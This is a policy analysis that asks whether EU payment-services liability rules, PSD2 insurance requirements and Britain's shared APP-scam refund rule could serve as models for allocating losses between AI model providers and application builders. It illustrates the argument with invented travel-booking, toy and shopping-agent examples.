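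In most cases, it would be a mistake to make the model provider refund the user first, because the builder of an AI application is usually the firm that deals with the user. A travel agency, for example, can look up a traveller's booking, while the model provider would first have to find out who she was. A direct copy of PSD2 would still make the model provider refund first, because it runs an API for other firms, as a bank does.

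So the application builder should normally pay first and then recover from the model provider. For this to be fair, the law would also have to override the disclaimers and liability caps in providers' standard terms, because otherwise small builders would pay for the model's faults.

Small builders are also the main weakness of the idea. Unlike a bank, a two-person travel start-up may have neither capital nor a supervisor, and could go bankrupt after a bad week. The law could make the model provider pay if the builder hasn't paid within, say, 30 days. But providers might then turn away start-ups that would have caused no trouble, so the scheme would need some other way for small firms to show they can pay.

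Spending limits would also help. Article 51 of the PSR lets customers set a maximum amount for their payments. If a customer raises the limit by app or phone, the increase takes effect only after four hours by default. An AI agent that makes purchases could work under a similar limit. If an agent can spend no more than €200 a day, its builder knows roughly how large a refund it may have to make.

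A next-day refund is possible only if the firm can calculate the loss by then. It could do this for the price of a booking or an unwanted purchase, but not for a burned child's injuries, so a family would still need the slower process of product liability. A bank's customer only has to say that she did not agree to the payment, and the bank must prove otherwise. The traveller would have to point to a wrong answer as well as a loss, which is harder but not unreasonable if she can retrieve the conversation.

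Model providers would probably object, as banks do, to paying for services that earn them nothing, but their objection would be much weaker because they charge for access. Suppose, with invented figures, that a booking agent built on a rented model handles 100,000 bookings a month and that faults in the model spoil two of them, at €800 each. The provider would owe €1,600 a month in refunds, or 1.6 cents per booking, which it could add to its price.

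### Could each firm prove its part from its logs?

Payments law can require each firm to prove its own part because that part is fairly clear. For example, a log can show whether a login check passed. An AI application's logs can also settle some disputes, if somebody kept the full request.

| What the request contained | What the model answered | Whose part failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date terms that allowed refunds | She can have a full refund | Agency's |
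| Current terms that ruled out refunds | She can have a full refund | Model provider's |
| No booking terms at all | She can have a full refund | Unclear |

If the request contained no terms, the agency should have supplied them, and the model should perhaps have responded that it lacked the information. Even perfect logs from both firms would not settle who was at fault. The talking bear raises the same problem. The model provider can prove which version of the model ran and that it returned the text about matches without any technical breakdown. Such evidence would be a good defence for a payment firm, but here it proves only that the model gave a child the answer.

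A rule modelled on PSD2 would therefore need to define when a model is working properly. The provider might have to show that the model met the limits described in its documentation, for instance by running the saved request 100 times on the same version. If it had deleted that version, it could not make the comparison and would fail to prove that the model had worked. Providers would then have a reason to keep old versions for as long as users can bring claims, even if this were not a legal requirement.

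Keeping the conversations raises a greater privacy concern. When third-party providers have to use a bank's ordinary customer website because no dedicated interface is available, Article 45 of the PSR requires them to log the data they read and delete the logs after three years. A child's conversations with a toy are much more intimate than payment records. The builder could keep the text while the provider keeps only a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. The provider could later confirm that the builder's copy was genuine without having stored the conversation. This would not help a user whose builder had lost the text, so a builder without records should lose the dispute.

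In payments, the bank bears most losses whose cause cannot be determined from the logs. In AI applications, the builder would bear them if it paid first, and they would probably be more common because a wrong answer often has more than one cause. Splitting these losses equally might work better. In the invented figures for the travel chatbot, an equal split was the only one compared that gave both firms enough reason to take precautions.

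### Would a cap on each transaction suit model providers?

On liability, a model provider resembles the technical supplier in Article 58 at least as much as a bank. It supplies part of someone else's service, earns a small fee per use and never deals with the user. A liability cap would also address its complaint that it cannot sell access cheaply if every customer might bring an enormous claim.

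The cap in Article 58 depends on the size of the payment, whereas the caps in model providers' contracts depend on the customer's fees. The two kinds of cap give the same result for a single small loss but very different results for a widespread fault. Suppose a travel agency pays €2,000 a month for its model, and a fault in the model makes the agency's software book wrong flights at €800 each.

| | One user affected | 300 users affected |
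|---|---|---|
| Total refunds the agency pays | €800 | €240,000 |
| It recovers, if the cap is a year's fees | €800 | €24,000 |
| It recovers, if the cap is the value of each booking | €800 | €240,000 |

A cap on each transaction would let the agency recover its refunds, but not compensation for a wedding that one of the travellers missed. For AI agents that spend money, this seems clearly better than a cap based on fees. The provider might still worry about a fault that affects a thousand agencies at once, since those bookings could add up to €240 million. It could reasonably ask for an overall ceiling too, if that ceiling is high enough to give it a real incentive to prevent such faults.

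Capping liability at the value of the transaction does not work for answers that have no price, such as instructions for lighting a match. Even where a request to a model has a price, it may be a fraction of a cent, so the cap would reduce nearly every claim to almost nothing. The Product Liability Directive also forbids firms to cap what an injured person can claim, so a cap could apply only to claims between firms.

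Article 58 also makes the supplier liable only for failing to support one particular check, not for any harm its product causes. A comparable rule for model providers would have to name the functions they must deliver, such as running a filter for child users when the builder switches it on, or using the model version the builder selected. A provider could hardly object to paying for failing to do something so specific. But much of what goes wrong with models would fall outside any such list and would need a broader rule.

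The platforms' duty to check advertisers may be easier to transfer to model providers. A provider could ask builders who offer financial or medical advice for proof of any authorisation they need, and check it against the public register. PIRG's experience of signing up as a developer suggests that most providers do not do this. Toymakers are harder to check because there is no comparable register for them.

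### Should builders get notice of model changes?

The case for notice of changes is stronger for models than for bank interfaces. A change to a bank's interface often makes the third-party provider's software fail visibly, whereas an application keeps running after a model update but may give different answers.

Suppose a toymaker has 500 test conversations, each half an hour long. The current model gives an unsafe answer in 5 of them, and the new version does so in 40. With two months' notice and access to both versions, the toymaker can find this out in its office, then add a filter, shorten the conversations or change supplier. Without notice, it may find out from a parent. (These figures are invented too.)

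Some providers already let builders choose a dated version of a model, and announce when they will retire it. A legal duty would extend these practices to builders whose provider updates models without notice. It would have to cover changes in a model's behaviour as well as its technical interface. Providers adjust models and filters often, however, and two months' notice of every adjustment would overwhelm builders with messages. A workable rule might cover new model versions, changes to safety filters and any change that noticeably worsens results on the tests in the provider's documentation.

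Providers would need an exception for emergencies. If someone finds a way to make a model explain how to build a weapon, the provider should fix the flaw the same day. The current payment rules make such an exception for urgent changes to a bank's interface. A model provider could tell builders about an urgent change immediately afterwards and keep the old version available for testing, but not for public use.

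Notice would also make it easier to divide a loss. A toymaker that had two months to test a new version and switched without trying it would have a weak claim against the provider. A provider that changed the model without telling anyone should have to prove that the change did not cause the harm.

Banks that build on rented models may get such notice before toymakers do. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs financial firms' technology risks, already requires that their contracts for critical services make the supplier report developments that could materially affect the service. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports that European regulators have signalled that DORA could reach specialist AI companies. A model provider that had to warn banks about changes could send the same warning to its other customers at almost no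 extra cost.

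## Compulsory insurance for European third-party providers

A bank's right to recover a refund is worth little if the third-party provider at fault cannot pay. In the earlier example of a bug that charges 1,000 customers €400 each, the provider would owe €400,000. It may have little more than the €50,000 of capital that PSD2 requires of firms that start payments. A firm that only reads account data needs no minimum capital.

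PSD2 therefore requires both kinds of firm to hold professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims over mistakes in their work, or a comparable guarantee, such as a bank's promise to pay on their behalf. Canada has proposed a similar condition for its own scheme.

### Authorisation, the register and certificates

A firm that wants to initiate payments applies to the regulator in its home country for authorisation. It submits a business plan, a description of its security measures and evidence that its managers are competent and of good repute. A firm that only reads accounts follows a lighter procedure called registration. Both types of firm must submit their insurance contract and show how they calculated the minimum cover, according to the European Banking Authority's *Consideration of own funds requirements as a comparable guarantee to the PII*, an official answer to a question from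 a national regulator.

The regulator adds each firm it approves to a public register. The European Banking Authority, the EU's banking agency, combines the national registers into a central one. In its advice on reforming PSD2, the European Banking Authority (2022) counted 400 third-party providers that were not banks.

The firm also needs a qualified certificate, a digital identity document it buys from an approved issuer. The certificate lists the firm's authorisation number, the services it may provide and its regulator. The bank's software checks the certificate when the firm's software connects, so the bank can recognise an authorised firm it has never dealt with before.

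A firm's certificate can remain valid after the regulator withdraws its authorisation if the issuer is slow to revoke the certificate. A bank can also check the register, but that may be out of date too. The European Banking Authority recommended that national regulators send it updates automatically and in real time. The certificate also doesn't show whether the firm still has insurance, so the bank has to rely on the regulator for that.

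A builder's key for a model API is much less informative. It identifies an account with the model provider, but no public authority has checked the firm that holds the account.

### How much cover a firm needs

The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on Professional Indemnity Insurance under PSD2* (2017) give national regulators a formula:

**minimum cover per year = risk profile + type of activity + size of activity**

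For a firm that starts payments, the three parts work as follows:

- **Risk profile.** This is the value of all refund requests from users and banks in the past 12 months, plus an amount based on the number of payments.
- **Type of activity.** The firm adds €50,000 if it also runs a business outside payments, unless it can show that this business does not put its payment services at risk.
- **Size of activity.** This amount depends on the total value of the payments.

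The formula counts a falling share of each band of payments.

| Share that counts | Number of payments | Total value of payments |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Up to 10,000 | Up to €500,000 |
| 25% | 10,000 to 100,000 | €500,000 to €1 million |
| 10% | 100,000 to 1 million | €1 million to €5 million |
| 5% | 1 million to 10 million | €5 million to €10 million |
| 0.025% | Above 10 million | Above €10 million |

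The formula turns the number of payments directly into euros, so the first 10,000 payments add €4,000. A new firm uses its forecasts. If any of its figures for refund requests, number of payments or value of payments is below €50,000, the regulator raises that figure to €50,000, so a new firm needs at least €150,000 of cover.

Two invented firms serve as an example. The first is new and expects to start 20,000 payments totalling €1 million in its first year and receive €5,000 of refund requests. The second is an established firm that also sells accounting software. Last year it started 5 million payments totalling €400 million and received €60,000 of refund requests.

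| | New small firm | Established larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | €50,000 (raised from €5,000) | €60,000 |
| Number of payments | €50,000 (raised from €6,500) | €316,500 |
| Type of activity | €0 | €50,000 |
| Value of payments | €325,000 | €1,072,500 |
| **Minimum cover** | **€425,000** | **€1,499,000** |

The larger firm handles 400 times as much money but needs only about 3.5 times as much cover. The small firm's cover could refund more than two fifths of its payments for the year. If a bug at the larger firm affected one payment in a hundred, the refunds would come to €4 million, and its cover would leave €2.5 million unpaid. Requiring high cover relative to payments is defensible for a new firm, because nobody has yet tested its software at scale and one bug could affect every payment. Low relative cover for large firms is harder to defend, unless one assumes that they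 can pay the rest themselves.

The results are stranger for firms that read accounts, whose formula uses the number of accounts and clients instead of the number and value of payments. An established firm with 10,000 clients, 20,000 accounts and no refund requests needs only €9,015 of cover, which is less than €1 per client. A thief who stole all their transaction histories could easily cause more damage than that would cover.

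Insurance often has an excess, which is the first part of each claim that the insured firm pays itself. The guidelines forbid any excess that could prevent users or banks from getting their money. Firms must also review the amount of cover at least once a year.

### Difficulties in buying cover, and what PSD3 changes

When PSD2 took effect in 2018, many firms struggled to buy the insurance it required. The European Banking Authority reported that insurers did not understand the new business and often charged a lot for cover. In some countries no insurer offered it, so firms had to look abroad, which was harder for small ones. Insurers were reluctant to sell policies without an excess, and some policies contained clauses that conflicted with PSD2 on matters such as cyber-attacks. These problems delayed some firms' entry to the market and kept others out.

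By 2022 the Authority found that the market had settled and insurance was less of an obstacle, though it still held up some applications. It proposed letting new firms hold capital instead while they applied, then buy insurance soon after approval. The European Commission took up this idea in 2023. *PSD2 is getting a makeover*, a note by the insurance broker Superscript, describes the Commission's proposal to accept €50,000 of capital at the licensing stage only.

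Most member states wanted capital to be a lasting alternative to insurance. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency Discussion Note* (2025) reports that they supported wording that would stop regulators from ruling out a firm's own capital as a guarantee, but warns that countries might apply the wording differently.

The new rules are in PSD3, a directive on authorisation that accompanies the PSR. Berryman reports that the Council adopted its position on both laws on the same day. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the April text of the directive, lets a firm use capital above its required minimum instead of insurance. The firm must show that the money will remain available for claims even if it becomes insolvent. The European Banking Authority had already published an answer allowing this under PSD2,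 so the directive mostly gives firms more certainty.

The option will help well-funded firms most. If the formula stays the same, the small firm above would have to set aside €425,000 on top of its €50,000 minimum. Insurance would cost it €12,750 a year at a hypothetical rate of 3 per cent of the cover. Few start-ups could afford to lock up that much capital, so for most of them the option is useful mainly when no insurer will sell them a policy.

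PSD3 also requires the firm to cover any excess itself, to have its insurance in place when it starts offering services, and to monitor that insurance continuously. The European Banking Authority must draft new standards for the minimum amount within a year of the directive's entry into force, which gives it a chance to correct the low figures for account data. Existing firms will have to show that they meet the new conditions to keep operating after a transition of 27 months, or 30 in exceptional cases, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026).

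### The market for AI liability insurance

A builder's ordinary insurance may already cover some harm from AI. A general liability policy typically pays for injuries that a firm's products cause, so it could cover a burn caused by a talking bear unless a clause excludes it. Many policies do not mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that the market is split, with no clear standard, and that this omission could lead to disputed claims.

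Some American insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Since January 2026, they have been able to add standard clauses that remove generative AI from general liability policies (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). ISO, which drafts common wording for American insurers, wrote the clauses. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, cites data showing 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August. No state-licensed ("admitted") insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover.

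*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that similar exclusions are spreading through errors and omissions policies, the American counterpart of professional indemnity insurance. A travel agency would need such a policy to cover losses caused by bad advice. The trade press has not established what share of policies contain the exclusions, and brokers have an interest in telling clients to buy more cover. But even a modest number of exclusions matters if insurers apply them to the firms with the greatest AI risks.

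Broadly worded exclusions could also affect firms that use AI only incidentally. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over coverage. For instance, if a toymaker used a chatbot to write the instructions for an ordinary toy oven and a child was burned, the toymaker's insurer might argue that the injury arose out of AI.

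Specialist insurers, by contrast, are offering cover for AI systems. Munich Re, a German insurance group, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a system before insuring it, and the policy can pay if the system later gets worse, for example if a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95 to 85 per cent. AIUC, an American start-up, publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Auditors check a firm's safeguards, testers try to make its agent misbehave, and insurers use the results to help set a price.

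If an insurer expected 5 per cent of a system's answers to be wrong from the start, a policy that covers deterioration in accuracy may pay nothing for those errors, though one of them could cost a traveller £800. A law requiring builders to buy insurance would have to specify which losses the policy must cover. Otherwise a builder could comply by buying the cheapest policy, even one that excluded generative AI.

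### What an equivalent formula would need

The European formula could work reasonably well for AI agents that spend money. Suppose a travel agency's AI agent books 10,000 trips a year at €800 each, and travellers ask for €8,000 in refunds. Without any addition for the agency's other business, the formula gives €887,000 of cover. That would pay for about 1,100 wrong bookings, or 11 per cent of the year's total.

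It fails for the talking bear, which has no transactions. If the regulator used the formula for account data and counted each of 5,000 children as one client with one account, an established toymaker with no past claims would need €3,265 of cover. The burned child's family in the earlier example claimed €400,000. For injuries, the minimum should depend on the cost of one serious claim, however few customers the firm has. EU law does this for motor insurance by setting minimum amounts of cover for an accident.

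Pricing that cover is difficult because serious injuries are rare. Suppose one company's bears hold a million conversations in a year and no child gets hurt. The true rate could still be as high as three injuries per million conversations, at 95 per cent confidence. At €400,000 per injury, the average yearly cost of claims could be anywhere from almost nothing to €1.2 million.

If 100 similar toymakers pooled their records, they might find 10 injuries in 100 million conversations. The average cost for each toymaker would then be about €40,000 a year, and an insurer could be fairly confident that the true figure was between €19,000 and €74,000. The records would need to include:

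- the number of conversations, the type of product and the age of its users
- the model and its version, and any filters the builder had added
- what went wrong, how much the firms paid and, if known, whose part had failed.

The model version matters because an injury rate measured on last year's model may be wrong for this year's. Payment firms have a simpler task because each refund request already comes with an amount. A first-payer rule for AI applications would create similar records of financial losses, but legislators would probably have to require firms to report injuries. Legislators need not wait for perfect data. The European Banking Authority wrote its formula before PSD2 took effect, when firms had no record of claims under the new rules.

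More data would not remove the risk created by many builders sharing one model. If a model update weakened the safeguards in all 100 companies' bears and caused 100 injuries in a year, the claims would total €40 million, ten times the expected amount. A bug at a payment firm usually affects only that firm's users, so an insurer can spread the risk more easily.

Model providers' contracts make this worse for builders' insurers. An insurer that pays a claim can generally take over the builder's right to recover from the model provider, but the standard terms cap that recovery at a year's fees or less. Builders' premiums would therefore cover the provider's faults as well as the builders' own. If the law overrode those caps, insurers could recover more from the firm that can fix the model, and should be able to charge builders less.

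### Would compulsory cover keep small builders out?

Compulsory insurance would probably keep some AI builders out of the market, at least at first. Third-party providers had trouble buying insurance even though their services were few and fairly similar. AI builders are far more numerous, and their products range from recipe apps to agents that spend money. If insurers refused to cover a type of product, the requirement would amount to a ban on builders of that product who didn't have enough capital to use in place of insurance.

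The European experience is also somewhat encouraging, because insurers learned to serve the new market within about four years. They may have been more willing because the law guaranteed them customers. But the delay hurt entrants, and those that gave up do not appear in the register.

Legislators could reduce the damage by requiring cover only for products that can cause serious losses. Suppose the cheapest policy costs €3,000 a year. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a firm earning €300,000, but more than a student makes from a recipe app that earns €2,000. Exempting the student seems sensible. Exempting toy makers only because they are small would be a mistake, because a toy bear can badly injure a child even if the company sells only 500 of them.

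A model provider could also buy a group policy for its small customers and add the cost to its API price. It already measures how much each customer uses the model, so the premium would be easy to divide. Google Cloud did something similar in 2025, when it arranged for insurers to offer its customers policies covering some AI risks. But a builder that relied on a group policy would depend more on its provider, and could lose its insurance along with its access if the provider suspended it. The policy would need to keep covering products already sold, since a family might bring a claim months after the suspension.

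## Britain's scam refunds: two payment firms share each loss

Insurance helps a firm pay its share of a loss, but firms may still spend months arguing over their shares. Britain has avoided this argument for one kind of fraud by fixing the shares in advance. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks someone into sending him money, for example for a car that does not exist. Since 7 October 2024, the victim's bank has had to refund her, and the firm that holds the fraudster's account has had to repay the bank half, even if neither firm did anything wrong.

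This general payments rule extends well beyond open banking, covering ordinary transfers from a banking app as well as payments started through a third-party provider. It applies whoever the fraudster pretends to be, whereas the EU's planned refund covers only bank impersonation. If model providers and application builders shared losses in a similar way, they would not have to work out whether the model or the application caused a loss.

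### How a claim works

The Payment Systems Regulator, which designed the rule, explains whom it protects in its guide *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025). Individuals, very small businesses and small charities can claim if both accounts are in the UK and the money moved through Faster Payments, the system behind most British bank transfers. (A nearly identical rule covers CHAPS, a system for large payments.) They cannot claim for payments abroad or disputes with an honest seller, or if they moved money to their own account at a crypto exchange and paid the fraudster from there.

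The victim has 13 months from her last payment to report the scam to her bank. The bank must alert the receiving firm within two business hours, and that firm has three business days to send any relevant information. The bank alone decides the claim. It normally has five business days to pay, though it can pause this period while it waits for information, up to a limit of 35 business days. After the refund, the receiving firm has five business days to pay its half.

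The bank can refuse a customer who took part in the fraud. It can also refuse one who was grossly negligent in failing to do any of the following:

- heed a warning from her bank or the police
- report the scam promptly
- answer the bank's reasonable questions
- agree to a police report.

The bank has the burden of proof and cannot use its terms to shift that burden to the customer. A warning counts only if it includes a clear assessment of how likely the particular payment is to be a scam, so a general notice about fraud is not enough. The bank cannot deny a customer a refund for negligence if she was vulnerable in a way that made it harder for her to protect herself.

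The receiving firm pays half because it gave the fraudster an account and can see the payments coming into it. The regulator thought these firms needed a stronger financial reason to look for fraud.

### One claim below the cap and one above it

Pay.UK, the company that runs Faster Payments, publishes the detailed *FPS Reimbursement Rules* (2026). They calculate the refund as follows:

**refund = the loss or £85,000, whichever is smaller, minus an excess of up to £100**

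The table assumes that the bank applies the full excess.

| | Loss of £2,000 | Loss of £100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that counts | £2,000 | £85,000 |
| Refund to the victim | £1,900 | £84,900 |
| Receiving firm pays | £950 | £42,450 |
| Victim's bank pays | £950 | £42,450 |
| Victim loses | £100 | £15,100 |

The bank may refund more than the rules require, but it must cover the extra itself. If it waives the excess on the £2,000 claim, the receiving firm still owes £950 and the bank bears £1,050. If it refunds the whole £100,000, it still recovers only £42,450. A vulnerable customer pays no excess, so the two firms share the extra £100 equally, but the cap still applies.

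If the victim of the smaller scam sent £1,200 to an account at one firm and £800 to an account at another, the two firms would owe £570 and £380. The bank has some reason to judge claims carefully, because it bears at least half of every refund it approves.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *PSR APP Scams engagement Session 1*, a set of slides from March 2024, gives the originally planned cap as £415,000. The regulator lowered it to £85,000 shortly before the rule took effect, partly to protect payment firms' finances. It expected the lower cap to cover 99.8 per cent of scams in full, but only 90 per cent of the money lost, because a few victims lose very large sums.

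### Payments started through a third-party provider

A third-party provider's liability depends on whether it receives the money. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) gives the example of a fake car dealer who sends his victim a link to pay through such a provider.

If the provider only passes the order to the victim's bank, and the money goes straight to the fraudster's bank, the two banks share the refund and the provider pays nothing. If the provider collects the money in an account of its own before passing it on to the dealer, it counts as the receiving firm and owes half. (A firm needs more than permission to start payments if it wants to hold money for sellers like this.)

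On a £2,000 scam, the provider would therefore owe nothing or £950, even if it had checked the dealer equally well in both cases. This gives providers a reason not to hold the money. It also excuses a firm that could perhaps have prevented the scam by refusing to serve the dealer. A law for AI applications would have to name model providers directly to avoid this gap, since they almost never handle the user's money.

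### What changed in the first year

The best evidence on the rule's effects is Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned and published in July. The consultancy collected data from 23 payment firms and interviewed firms, consumer groups and others. It compared scams from April to December 2023 with those from October 2024 to September 2025, the rule's first year. It left out the months in between because firms were already preparing for the rule.

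Frontier had no control group because the rule applied to the whole market from the same day. To compare the two periods fairly, it counted only scams that victims reported within six months. Its estimate is therefore weak evidence about investment scams, which victims may take 18 months on average to report.

| | Before the rule | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
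| Scam payments per month | About 39,600 | About 34,700 |
| Share of all scam losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

After adjusting for the time of year, Frontier found that losses had fallen by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. The firms paid about as much in refunds as before, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller total. Their other costs rose by between £44 million and £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud.

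This comparison cannot show how much of the fall the rule caused. The technical volume of Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) lists several other measures from the same period. In October 2024, for example, more firms had to start checking that an account's name matched the one the payer typed, and a new law gave firms longer to hold suspicious payments. But scams might have increased without the rule, partly because AI has given fraudsters better tools.

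Frontier's comparison between firms is more informative. Many large banks joined a voluntary refund code in 2019. In 2023, the code's members refunded 68 per cent of their customers' scam losses, while firms outside it refunded 17 per cent. Receiving firms generally paid nothing, whether or not they had joined. The new rule therefore changed incentives most for receiving firms and for sending firms outside the code, and Frontier found the clearest signs of new effort among these firms.

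The five firms where scam money made up the largest share of payments received cut that share by 52 to 94 per cent. The five with the lowest shares cut theirs by at most 23 per cent, and some did not cut it at all. Part of this difference might have appeared anyway, because the worst firms had the most room to improve and a very bad year is often followed by a better one.

However, the interviews support Frontier's explanation. One firm outside the code said its new liability had prompted a review led by its chief executive, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" that followed. A member of the code said that without the rule it would not have made major changes to how it finds fraudsters' accounts during another large programme. This is fairly good evidence that liability changed what firms did, though the £73 million is a much less certain measure of the result.

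The regulator had also been publishing the largest banks' scam figures since October 2023. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with competitors, but Frontier found little sign that publication led them to do more against fraud. Publishing a league table of AI incidents might similarly achieve little unless AI firms also had to pay for the incidents.

### Why the regulator's figure is 88 per cent

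The Payment Systems Regulator's online dashboard (2026) shows that victims got back 88 per cent of the money they lost to APP scams between October 2024 and March 2026, counting only claims that firms have accepted. Frontier's figure is lower, at 65 per cent, because it compares refunds with all confirmed scam losses.

Suppose victims lose £100 million. Firms reject claims worth £26 million, because the payments fall outside the rule or the customer was grossly negligent. They accept the other £74 million and refund £65 million of it. The missing £9 million consists of excesses, losses above the cap and individual payments that the firms rejected within an accepted claim. Victims have recovered 65 per cent of all their losses, or 88 per cent of the losses in accepted claims. (These amounts are invented to match the two published rates.)

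The dashboard compares its rate of 88 per cent with a 2024 rate of 61 per cent from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, but states that the two cover different claims. UK Finance reports 64 per cent for 2025, so most of the apparent jump comes from the change of method. In a statement on the evaluation, the Payment Systems Regulator gives a rate of 97 per cent for claims within the rule's scope. The regulator also credits the policy with the full £73 million fall in losses, although Frontier concludes only that the rule caused at least part of it.

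Refunds still depend heavily on where the victim banks. Frontier found that individual firms refunded between 21 and 94 per cent of their customers' losses, though some of this variation comes from how firms record claims.

### Objections to the rule

Critics feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. The £100 excess is meant to limit it. There is little sign of such carelessness so far. Firms rejected 3 per cent of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, and 2 per cent in early 2026. They rejected even fewer on the grounds that the customer had taken part in the fraud.

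These figures are only somewhat reassuring. Firms told Frontier that gross negligence was hard to prove, so they may be paying some careless customers. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground, while others never used it. In a January 2025 survey, only 24 per cent of consumers knew that the rule existed, so most people were unlikely to take more risks because of it. Carelessness could still increase as awareness grows. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The consultation will consider clearer guidance on customer caution.

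Another worry was that the rule would be too expensive for small payment firms. For most firms in Frontier's sample, yearly refund costs either fell or rose by less than 0.5 per cent of revenue. Three had larger increases, including one of 2.6 per cent of revenue. Frontier found no clear evidence that firms had left the market or that fewer had entered, but one year is a short time to see either.

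Some smaller firms pay more because they hold more fraudsters' accounts. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports that in the first half of 2024, firms outside the 14 largest banking groups received scam money at 41 times those groups' rate. A higher bill seems fair for a firm with weak checks, but it is harder on a new firm that makes one expensive mistake, which is a good reason to keep the cap.

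Fraudsters also seem to have moved some of their activity to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses to scams that sent money abroad were fairly stable until 2023, then rose from £21 million that year to £60 million in 2025. Scams through crypto exchanges grew too, though that growth began well before the rule.

The £73 million fall in losses exceeds firms' extra costs by £17 million to £29 million a year. Frontier adds an estimated £18 million for scams that victims have not yet reported. If the rule caused all of the £39 million increase in scams abroad, the result is between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the rule probably does more good than harm, because scams would otherwise have grown. That is plausible, but the results from the rule's first year do not prove it.

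The banks' main complaint was that online platforms pay nothing. UK Finance (2022) objected that the plan put all the liability on payment firms and ignored the technology companies whose services fraudsters use to find victims. In the regulator's data, 69 per cent of scams appear to start on online platforms, but those scams account for only 30 per cent of the money lost. Scams that start with calls and texts account for another 31 per cent.

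This objection seems right, because a bank can stop a payment but cannot take down the advertisement that tricked the customer. The regulator wants technology and telecoms firms to do much more, and has promised new data on which platforms fraudsters use. The EU has gone further by agreeing that platforms must compensate banks in some cases. For AI applications, the comparable mistake would be to split losses between the builder and the model provider and ignore a reseller that had removed a safety filter.

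UK Finance also warned that the rule would hold back open banking payments. Frontier found that extra approval screens may have deterred some users, but the share of payments users completed stayed broadly stable at the one provider that supplied data.

### What equal shares would do to AI firms' effort

Model providers are now in much the same position as receiving firms were before October 2024. They can prevent some losses, but their contracts leave most of the cost with builders. Nobody has tried a fixed split for AI applications, but the British experience suggests that providers would do more to prevent losses if their share rose from almost nothing to half.

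Bearing half of each loss may still not be enough to make a firm take worthwhile precautions, because the firm gains from a precaution only if it prevents losses of more than twice its cost. The table shows this with invented yearly figures for a shopping agent that sometimes orders the wrong item.

| Precaution | Cost | Losses prevented | Saving to a firm that bears half | Does the firm take it? |
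|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder asks users to confirm each order | £10,000 | £60,000 | £30,000 | Yes |
| Builder has a second model check each order | £20,000 | £30,000 | £15,000 | No |
| Provider fixes a fault that affects only this builder | £20,000 | £30,000 | £15,000 | No |
| Provider fixes a fault that affects 20 such builders | £20,000 | £600,000 | £300,000 | Yes |

All four precautions would prevent more loss than they cost, but the firms take only two of them. If the builder bore the whole loss, it would pay for the second model, but the provider would have no financial reason to fix either fault.

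An unequal split could work better here. If the builder bore 70 per cent of the loss, it would save £21,000 by adding the second model, just enough to justify doing so. The provider would bear 30 per cent and still save £180,000 by fixing the widespread fault. The British split is a sensible starting point, but legislators should be willing to change it once they have data on claims.

Equal shares are also easier for banks to accept, because a large bank sends some scam payments and receives others. Suppose its customers send £10 million to fraudsters at other firms, and fraudsters with accounts at the bank receive £10 million from other firms' customers. The bank pays £5 million towards each, and the £10 million total is the same as it would pay if sending firms bore the full loss. Model providers and application builders do not usually swap roles like this, so they would probably fight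 much harder over the percentages.

### When equal shares would be unfair

In a typical APP scam, both firms have some chance to stop the payment. The bank can question its customer, and the receiving firm can notice that a new account is taking in large sums. With an AI application, sometimes only one firm can prevent the harm, as with the travel agency's out-of-date booking terms or a fault that the provider introduces without notice.

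Equal shares could also make careful builders pay for careless ones. Suppose two builders use the same model, and each wrong order costs £50. The careful builder's agent makes 10 wrong orders a year, costing £500, and the careless builder's makes 200, costing £10,000. The provider pays half of the total, £5,250, and recovers it by charging each builder an extra £2,625. With its own £250 share, the careful builder pays £2,875 for mistakes that cost £500.

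The provider could avoid this by charging each builder according to its record of claims, as insurers do. Otherwise, its most careful customers might leave. But a new builder has no record, so the provider might charge it a high price or turn it away.

A law could also let a firm off its share if the logs contain proof that the other firm broke a specific duty. A builder that switched off a safety filter could bear the whole loss, as could a provider that ran the wrong version of the model. These exceptions would need to be few, because each one brings back some of the disputes that fixed shares are meant to prevent. Britain does not let a receiving firm escape its half by proving it had good fraud checks.

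### Which AI harms would suit a fixed split?

Fixed shares work best when there are many similar claims. British customers made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, and the average refund on an accepted claim was about £1,050. On Frontier's figures, the rule added £13 million to £14 million a year in administrative and reporting costs, or less than £50 per claim. It would cost the two firms far more to investigate who was at fault. A firm with thousands of claims can also tolerate overpaying on some, since it will underpay on others.

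A shared-refund scheme would probably best fit wrong purchases and bookings by AI agents. Each has a price, and the user can compare what she asked for with what the agent bought. The provider can make the model more reliable, and the builder can add a confirmation step. There may not yet be enough of these mistakes to justify a national scheme, but their number should grow as more people let agents spend money.

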